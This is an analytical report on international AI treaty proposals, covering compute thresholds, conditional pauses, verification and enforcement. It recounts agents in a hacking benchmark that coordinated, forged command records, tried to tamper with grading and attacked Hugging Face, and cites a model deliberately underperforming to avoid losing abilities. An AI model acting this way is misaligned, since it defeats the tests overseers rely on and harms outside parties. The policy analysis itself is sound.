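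Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. Parekh puts the American lead at about nine months, up from between three and six. If open Chinese models stay that close, refusing chips to a country might delay its access to a dangerous capability by less than a year. The country also would not need American hardware to run these models, since Chinese chips already run popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

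This weakens the scheme most as a protection against misuse, because criminals and terrorists can often make do with a somewhat outdated model. It matters less for loss of control, at least where the danger comes from new models more capable than any yet released, because a country without many chips cannot train those, even if it can download existing ones.

Under Belfield's domestic rules, a regulator in a member country could test a model and forbid its release, but developers outside the agreement could still publish theirs. The agency would therefore need China's cooperation on open models even if it never inspected a Chinese data centre.

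### What members would get in return

Supporters of these schemes argue that critics focus too much on punishment and too little on what members would gain. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want large numbers of advanced chips. If they had to adopt proper regulation to get them, they would have a good reason to do so, though Belfield expects that they might resent the condition. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

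Access to markets could work the same way. Suppose that following the rules costs a country's AI industry 10% of its revenue, and that staying outside would close every certified market to it. Joining is then worthwhile once those markets provide more than 10% of the industry's revenue. A few large economies could therefore start without waiting for the rest of the world, and each new member would make it more expensive to stay out. This gives companies that depend on selling AI abroad a reason to join, but it would have little influence on a government that wants AI for its army or a developer that keeps its best model in-house to speed up research.

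Belfield's reply on China is that the present export controls shut it out, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would let it back in if it accepted checks. The offer could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

But the council uses that figure to argue against selling the chips, because they would help Chinese companies catch up. An offer big enough to bring China in would speed up the developer that most worries Washington, unless the agreement also limited what both countries could train. China would presumably also want its own inspectors, or neutral ones, in American data centres, but the United States could refuse without losing access to any chips.

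## A treaty that allows AI development until safety tests fail

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would let companies keep building more powerful models until AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Governments would then have to make them pause. Most inspection schemes would license large training runs but leave open when a developer has to stop.

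### What the treaty requires

1. The institutes choose a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. They can add other measures of risk.
2. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies test each model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They can examine some or all of its inner workings, such as its weights, as well as its answers.
3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
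4. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and its handling of risk. They also assess its safety culture, which nuclear inspectors do by interviewing staff and reading procedures.
5. Cloud companies verify who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses. Governments track chips and look for data centres, perhaps with an international body to carry out inspections.
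6. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments ensure that its development pauses.

Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models, unlike the Council of Europe's convention. It would need both the United States and China as members. Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the institutes to set the threshold's numerical value.

Some other treaty drafts reserve the most powerful models for a joint international laboratory, but Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt such a laboratory. They do not explain why, but the treaty's logic implies that a model that escapes its developers' control is as dangerous in a laboratory owned by many governments as in a private one. An exemption would also remove outside checks from the project with the most capable models.

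The treaty mainly targets loss of control. Barten, posting as Otto (2025), wrote in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that the treaty's scope excluded the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that does what its owners intend. A model that obeyed a dictator perfectly might pass every test for loss of control, so the treaty offers little protection against concentration of power.

### Who decides, and who has to pause

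The treaty does not settle what happens when the institutes can neither rule out an unacceptable risk nor establish one, which is probably the case for most frontier models. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments must pause it only if the institutes determine that it does. Evaluators might, for example, find nothing alarming but be unable to rule out that the model would escape control. Requiring the institutes to be convinced before development continues would make the treaty almost a ban, because nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe. But if development can continue until they find a danger, governments would be relying on tests that may have missed something.

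It is also unclear how much AI development a failed test would pause. The paper describes pausing the model that failed, whereas Otto describes a proposal "to pause AI" once the risks become unacceptable. In the race game, a country that pauses alone gets 0 while its rival gets 4, so a government would have a strong reason to overlook a bad result. If one failure paused everyone, both countries would get 3, but a country that was behind could then stop the leader by letting one of its own models fail.

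The institutes would not be neutral judges either. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that secrecy may keep institutes from running their most intrusive tests on foreign models, so each would have to accept the others' results. The American and British institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2024, but the two countries are allies. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although five Chinese institutions between them did similar work. China and the United States would have no more reason to trust each other's institutes than each other's private evaluators, and the paper sets out no procedure for settling disputes between them.

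### OpenAI's version

Altman and Brockman proposed a similar arrangement for AI companies in *People must remain in control of the future*, their essay for OpenAI of 30 November 2026. Companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than the treaty does.

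The essay also gives a reason for limits that ordinary safety tests do not address. Altman and Brockman write that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A model could therefore behave well in every test and still be too capable for people to oversee. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do.

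But Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss discussed earlier and has the same weaknesses. Faisal adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The treaty does not give a number either, but it names the bodies that would choose one and the governments that would enforce it.

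OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the careful ones do not fall behind. It says that pausing its own most capable models in 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". That is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, so it is odd that OpenAI's proposal has no enforcer. Earlier in the year the company wanted an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Anthropic's chief executive published principles for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, but OpenAI's essay covers only developers who are willing.

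### The break-in at Hugging Face

The treaty relies on tests revealing a danger before it causes serious harm. In July 2026 a danger appeared during a test, but the developer did not notice it until its agents had attacked another company.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. On 8 July the company began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs what followed.

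Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could see one another's activity in the system they all installed software from. One of them used that system to set up a message board that evening. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. One agent organised hundreds of others to look for ways around this check. Some tried to swap the target software for a version that was easier to break into, while others tried to alter their own records or tamper with the grading.

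On 11 July the agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 joined in. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had apparently never switched on the check they were trying to defeat. It also did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

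The break-in shows problems with a treaty that relies on tests. ExploitGym measures how well an agent can hack, but the danger came from agents cooperating, which nobody was trying to measure. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched, so evaluators who ran a few agents one at a time might well have seen nothing unusual.

The test itself also caused the harm. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A treaty that required frequent tests of the most capable models would therefore need strict containment rules, or the tests could cause the accidents the treaty is meant to prevent.

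Evaluators may not be able to trust the records either. The agents found a way to run one command while appearing to have run another. Wijk and colleagues found such forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the forgeries were small.

Their investigation also shows how much work an institute would face. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded both earlier incidents during training and a later attack on its own systems. The researchers also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An institute with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

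METR has since called for much deeper access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The treaty's model audits would cover some of this, but searching a company's training data would expose some of its most valuable secrets.

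### How much a clean test proves

Even careful tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Small changes to the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and evaluators cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that tests of AI capabilities were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. It also expected tighter security to make it harder for outside evaluators to get access, although a treaty would give them more to do.

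Part of the difficulty is statistical. If evaluators run a model n times and see no failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. To show that a model fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs, and a single run of a capable agent can last for days.

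That calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document saying a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. With the document, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. A treaty that paused any model with a high enough score for dangerous skills would create a similar incentive to score low. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, though not yet as well as people could.

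The agents of July 2026 detected that they were in a test, studied the scorer and planned around it. They were trying to score higher, so their behaviour doesn't prove that models hide dangerous abilities. But a dangerous model would need much the same skills to appear harmless.

A test score can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers difficult questions about biology may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti for tests whose results policymakers could not easily dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to create a biological weapon. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a quiz, but it would take longer, and developers might have a more capable model before it finished.

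### Too late, or argued away

Critics of a conditional pause can therefore argue that the trigger may come too late. In July the agents went from their first message to an attack on another company in about three days. An institute that tested models once a month could have missed the whole episode. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

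Governments and companies could also dismiss the evidence. OpenAI could have told an institute that the tasks were faulty, that the agents were only pursuing a higher score and that a more secure software store would fix the problem. Each point is partly true, but none shows that the next model will be safe. Trump and Kratsios knew about the break-in and still rejected global rules. The company and country furthest ahead are best placed to stop a dangerous model, but they also have the most to lose from a pause, which gives them the strongest motive to call the model safe.

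Supporters can reply that a conditional pause is less disruptive than a halt, because developers stop only if a danger appears. People who disagree about the risk could therefore accept the same treaty. Suppose a halt or pause causes a loss of 10 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. If d is the chance that the next models are dangerous and s is the chance that tests reveal this in time, a conditional pause has an expected loss of d × [10s + 100(1 − s)]. The table compares this with the alternatives.

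| Chance of danger (d) | No rule | Conditional pause, tests catch 60% | Conditional pause, tests catch 90% | Halt now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 23 | 9.5 | 10 |

Someone who puts the danger at 1% would reject a halt but could accept a conditional pause, while someone who puts it at 50% would prefer a halt unless tests caught about 89% of dangers. Both would prefer a conditional pause to no rule. Part of their disagreement would then be about how well the tests work, which researchers can study.

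There is some evidence that conditional proposals attract support. Company leaders as well as their staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which asked only for the means to slow down if necessary. But sceptics may sign a conditional treaty because they expect the pause never to happen, while worried people sign because they expect it soon. They would then disagree again at the first ambiguous test result, when a pause would be expensive.

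The table also makes the treaty look better than it is, because it leaves out false alarms and the cost of testing and assumes that tests stay equally good as the danger grows. More capable models are probably more dangerous and better at recognising tests, so s may be lowest when d is highest. A clean result could also do harm if it persuaded governments to let a developer use a model more widely than they would have allowed without the test.

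Governments could make the trigger harder to dispute by agreeing in advance on events that automatically start a pause, such as an agent leaving its test environment or forging its own records. The developer could resume only after explaining the event and showing that it had dealt with the cause. Under such a rule, the institutes would not have had to settle what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face before ordering a pause. But the pause would still have come after the break-in, so the rule would help only if the first serious failure was recoverable.

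## A treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence

If the first serious failure could be irreversible, governments would have to halt progress before a test shows that they need to. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement based on this principle in November 2025. It would ban training more capable general-purpose models until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using most existing AI.

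There were similar proposals before the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty banning AI systems above a set amount of computing power, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) is a broader plan. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, most with precedents from arms control.

### The limits

The rules on training depend on how much compute a run uses.

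1. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, submit the training code and give supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
3. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
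4. A model that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The fourth rule covers models that governments cannot recall. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters accept that people will keep using these models, but they want to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

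The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, is below what companies already use. A run of that size costs only about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model. Earlier treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up thousands of warheads. But those governments kept large fleets and arsenals, whereas this agreement would end frontier training altogether.

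Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need permission to move them. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a site was being used for, its operator would have to switch it off. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each chip to a declared site.

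The agreement would allow exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses. It would ban some research into better training methods, because a limit on computing power alone would become less effective as those methods improved.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the training limits immediately, which is much faster than an annual review. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments accepted it.

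The double veto makes the agreement easier for both countries to sign, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce against them. Any country may request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council approves the inspection by consensus, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a suspected secret data centre in China, and China could also reject individual inspectors.

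Each country could receive at most 20 such inspections a year. If satellite analysts flagged 100 innocent buildings in one country, inspectors would need five years to clear them all.

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has similar limits on training and chips but a council of fifteen, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the other countries in the treaty. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so a country suspected of a violation could no longer block one alone. But the United States and China might well refuse to sign a treaty that let other countries outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites.

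Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort, using its own intelligence agencies and everything the technical body learns. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. But in practice, the two most important members would have to rely heavily on spying on each other.

The council could amend the agreement without the consent of other members, so two governments could rewrite the rules for everyone else. In return, members would get access to AI chips, which the agreement denies to outsiders. India or France might reasonably want a seat on the council before accepting this, and the draft allows the council to add seats.

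### From a complaint to an attack

A country that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory and the council agreed, inspectors could enter a day later. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so it could break the limit before the answer was due. Such a run would not necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters set the limit well below the level they considered dangerous. The delay matters more if the violator has many more chips or much better methods.

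The penalties begin with economic sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence may take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". The member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre.

The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, limit harm to civilians, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to members and outsiders, including any country that had left the agreement.

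The council would review each attack afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed. The drafters want the threat to be explicit so that nobody underestimates how seriously members would take a violation. But a government could bomb a rival's data centre on evidence that later turned out to be wrong, and that government would sit on the only body the agreement provides to judge the attack.

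### Why the thresholds differ so much

Three other proposals rely on limits to computing power. The table lists their thresholds as compiled by Koopmanschap and Barten, with some corrections from the proposals themselves.

| Proposal | Training limit | Oversight begins at | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
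| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | Not set | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licences from 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a model's output; reports from 10¹⁸ |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that other proposals use and leaves the actual limit to a panel of experts, so its row needs to be read with some caution.

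The thousandfold gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ partly reflects different aims. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposed the higher limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025). He set it above any model that existed when he wrote, because he wanted the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence. For systems near human level, he relies on licences and much stricter legal liability. A developer would be liable, even without fault, for any harm caused by an AI that was at once highly capable, general and autonomous, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers of systems that lacked one of these properties could face lighter rules.

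Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI reaches human level, because human-level AI could automate the research that leads to superintelligence. They also think nobody can say how much compute is dangerous. They chose a low compute limit because one that is too high could be fatal, whereas one that is too low would mean losing some useful models.

The proposals also count different things. Aguirre's total includes the compute used to run a model as well as to train it, and his limit on speed applies to the model's output. That limit would allow a single AI system to use the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at a time. MIRI's limit on clusters only determines which sites inspectors must watch.

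Algorithmic progress makes the gap between the two limits smaller than it looks. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in just over six years what takes 10²⁷ today. The lower limit gives governments about six more years before developers can legally reach the same capability. MIRI published its draft a year ago, in late 2025. At the same rate of progress, a run at the limit would now produce a model about as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then, the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run.

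Aguirre's high limit is easier to enforce than MIRI's low one, but it leaves room for systems that could do great harm. Aguirre expects that verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because few others could come near 10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has well over a million H100-equivalents, could complete such a run in under a month. The MIRI draft requires governments to find clusters as small as 17 chips, which may be almost invisible, since satellites reliably detect only clusters of about 10,000 or more.

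### Hidden projects and open defiance

MIRI's researchers concede that hidden projects are a serious problem. They think that locating a cluster of 10,000 chips is probably feasible, that locating one of 1,000 is uncertain, and that locating one of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. To find hidden projects, they say governments should combine sales records, electricity data, interviews, sting operations and whistleblowers. The agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, which nuclear inspectors cannot offer.

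This would help most against large projects, which need many people. A smaller team might avoid attention by spreading the work over many small sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days, if splitting the work added little computation time. The MIRI draft forbids this, but each site would be small enough to escape routine monitoring.

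Inspections cannot stop a government that is willing to break the treaty openly. The United States could expel the inspectors and use Colossus 2 to exceed the MIRI limit within an hour. It would still need an unknown amount of time to build superintelligence, but far less than if it first had to build the data centres.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan leaves a short breakout time. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen it to a decade or more. They rejected this because it would stop people from using existing AI, and because they are optimistic that good verification and a credible threat of force would be enough. For that to work, governments would have to act within days against a nuclear-armed country that has not yet harmed anyone. The history of sanctions on North Korea gives little support for their optimism.

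The council could also limit chip production. A halt on training does not by itself stop countries from accumulating chips. If countries spent ten years building data centres to run existing models, a country that then broke the treaty would start with far more computing power than it has today.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would lengthen breakout time by building the halt into the chips. In one version, each chip could perform only a set number of operations before its owner needed a new licence from an international authority. If a government expelled the inspectors, its licences would run out and its chips would stop working. A firmware version could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced state might get round it. Tamper-proof hardware would be more secure but would take several years to develop. The United States and China would each want the power to veto a refusal to renew a licence,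 because a rival could misuse refusals. If either could force a renewal this way, the scheme would fail to restrain the two countries that matter most.

### New methods that need less compute

The agreement also assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of computing power, but a single invention can undermine this assumption. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold. A similar advance during a halt would, with little warning, make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to a run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the advance.

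Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is used. A cap on training does not limit this directly. MIRI's researchers saw early signs of a shift towards this approach in 2025, and said their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon but could become inadequate if they waited. Aguirre's limit on running speed deals with part of the problem, but he too accepts that better algorithms might eventually make computing power a poor measure of danger. He would then use rules based on capability or risk, which are much harder to verify.

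### Objections to halting at all

Some critics think a halt is unnecessary because society can adapt to AI as it has to other dangerous technologies. For example, companies can use AI to repair software before criminals attack it, and governments can prepare for new diseases. Scher and colleagues support such work but reply that attackers may have the advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders can eventually win, AI may be able to attack a power grid before the grid's owners have secured it.

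A related objection is that AI could solve the safety problem itself, so governments might need to pause only briefly while automated researchers learned to align more capable systems with human goals. The MIRI team doubts that an AI weak enough to be safe would be clever enough to do this quickly. A more capable AI might manage it, but people would have to trust that AI before they had solved the problem. This is a strong argument against relying on the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail, because people might be able to check a safety proposal that they could not have invented.

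Other critics fear that an authoritarian government could use the treaty's enforcement powers against its opponents. Inspectors would monitor data centres and training runs, and governments would keep track of researchers who knew how to build advanced AI. MIRI's researchers concede this risk but think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

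That comparison should be most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence to be controllable. MIRI's researchers mostly do not expect this, so in their view the owners would probably lose power along with everyone else. Their better argument is that the surveillance has a narrow purpose and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear secrets. Its weakness is that the halt could last for decades, giving governments time to find other uses for the surveillance.

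A long halt might also delay the benefits of more capable AI, including the cures that Amodei hopes for, which would harm people who are ill now. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the world could get most of the benefits from "Tool AI", meaning systems that are narrow, passive or not especially capable. The exceptions in the MIRI draft would preserve much of the benefit if narrow medical models can develop these cures, but a halt would sacrifice much more if the best results need general systems.

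Amodei's worry about leaving AI development to authoritarian powers is a good objection to a pause by the United States alone. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that also stops China, provided the United States can verify that China has stopped.

These disagreements concern how likely the danger is and how well a halt would work. Suppose, as before, that a halt causes a loss of 10 and a catastrophe a loss of 100. Let d be the chance that continued development leads to a catastrophe, and h the chance that a halt prevents it. The expected loss is 100d without a halt and 10 + 100d(1 − h) with one, so a halt is better if d × h is greater than 10%. Someone who puts d at 50% should therefore favour a halt even if it has only a 25% chance of working, while for someone who puts d at 10%, even a halt that is certain to work would only break even.

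MIRI's researchers would object to putting the loss from a catastrophe at 100. If a catastrophe means extinction and the loss is 10,000, a halt is worthwhile once d × h exceeds 0.1%. That is why they say a 10% risk should be enough to persuade governments. But the calculation leaves out the possibility of a war over a suspected violation, which could kill a great many people. If enforcing the treaty makes such a war likely, the case for a halt is weaker.

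### AI has begun to speed up AI research

The MIRI draft mostly regulates training. In 2025 its drafters thought this was enough because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that once an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people ran models, because the AI could invent methods that compensated for the limits on training.

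Three documents from November 2026 suggest this point is close. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI greatly accelerating research, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. In an amended S-1, the filing a company makes with American regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

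In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

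None of this shows that AI can run a laboratory alone. OpenAI's researchers may have chosen tasks they expected the agents to manage, and a task of a few hours is a small part of a research project. But AI could undermine the agreement without replacing researchers. If it doubled the speed at which methods improve, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. Making the limit a thousand times lower would then add about three years of delay instead of six. METR did not measure how fast methods improve, so these figures illustrate what its finding could mean and are not a forecast.

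The agreement would let people keep running existing models. In 2025 that was a modest concession, but a treaty that took effect now would let companies keep using the agents that are speeding up their research. The proposed ban on research would make much of this work illegal, but inspectors would have to detect it. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let a site run models but make it hard to train one. This wouldn't stop an agent from working on a better training method.

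Inspectors would therefore need to know what people were asking models to do. AI companies already look for requests about biological weapons, but MIRI's researchers could not tell how comprehensive this monitoring was. Requests for help with AI research would be harder to detect, since improving a training method can resemble ordinary programming. Looking for them would also expose private conversations and company secrets, perhaps to a foreign government.

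The exemption for small clusters could also let a small group use AI agents to do research at an unmonitored site, since sixteen H100s can run a trillion-parameter model. The group would have little computing power for testing the agents' ideas, which should slow it considerably. MIRI's researchers mention that the limit may have to fall to eight H100s, but even eight could hold the same model if its developers compressed it to half a byte per parameter.

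Governments would still need to find existing chips, track new ones and limit large training runs, as the draft proposes. But its relatively light treatment of running models now looks out of date. Governments that adopted the draft unchanged would leave open the route to superintelligence that the leading companies are already taking.

### Political support

Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They offered a staged version that begins with communication and transparency, and hoped leaders would go further once they understood the danger. Late that year, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

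The best-supported appeals of 2026, such as "Pacing the Frontier" and the declaration by the leaders of 20 countries, asked for less than a halt. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence come closer, but the company expects to raise them over time. These positions show that concern has spread to people with influence over AI, but a supporter of any of them could still oppose a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

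The United States and China would have to lead the agreement, but neither government is close to endorsing it. Trump has rejected much weaker global rules, and China has not offered to stop developing AI. Aguirre thinks each country would first have to decide independently that superintelligence was not in its interest, because major powers have rarely been kept from technologies they strongly want. He expects that view to spread only after an intense public education campaign or a serious AI-caused disaster.

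## Restricting AI research and deciding when a halt ends

A limit on computing power stops developers from training larger models, but they can still look for ways to get more out of the compute they are allowed. A halt meant to last for decades would therefore have to cover research too, which is harder to define and detect than a data centre. The halt would also need a rule for deciding when it ends.

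### Three ways around a cap

Scher and colleagues describe three ways in which research could make their proposed compute limit ineffective. The slowest is steady improvement in methods, which would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary home computers. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of up to a factor of 60. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 20 months instead of about six years.

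Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Governments could lower the cap on a schedule to match steady progress, but that schedule would not account for an unexpected invention.

The third way is a method outside deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks that underlies today's AI. Candidates include systems modelled more closely on the brain. The MIRI team thinks such methods would probably need far less compute, and concedes that its agreement would fail if they succeeded. A few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to develop such a method. This way is the most speculative of the three, but counting chips does the least to prevent it.

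A cap on compute might by itself slow research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which is 1/250 of the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires developers to report a training run. The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than it shows. The compute used to develop innovations was also rising about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

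Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give more reason for hope in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates from other research, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. At a modest level of performance, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced, but at the scale of 2017's training runs it was an estimated 77 times as efficient.

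If they are right, some of what looks like invention results from growing compute, so a cap on compute would hold it back too. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than a developer could train with 10²⁴ FLOP. Their result is therefore more reassuring about people with a few hidden chips than about companies training at the legal limit. Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That estimate may be too pessimistic, but a cap alone is unlikely to work for decades.

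### Which research to forbid

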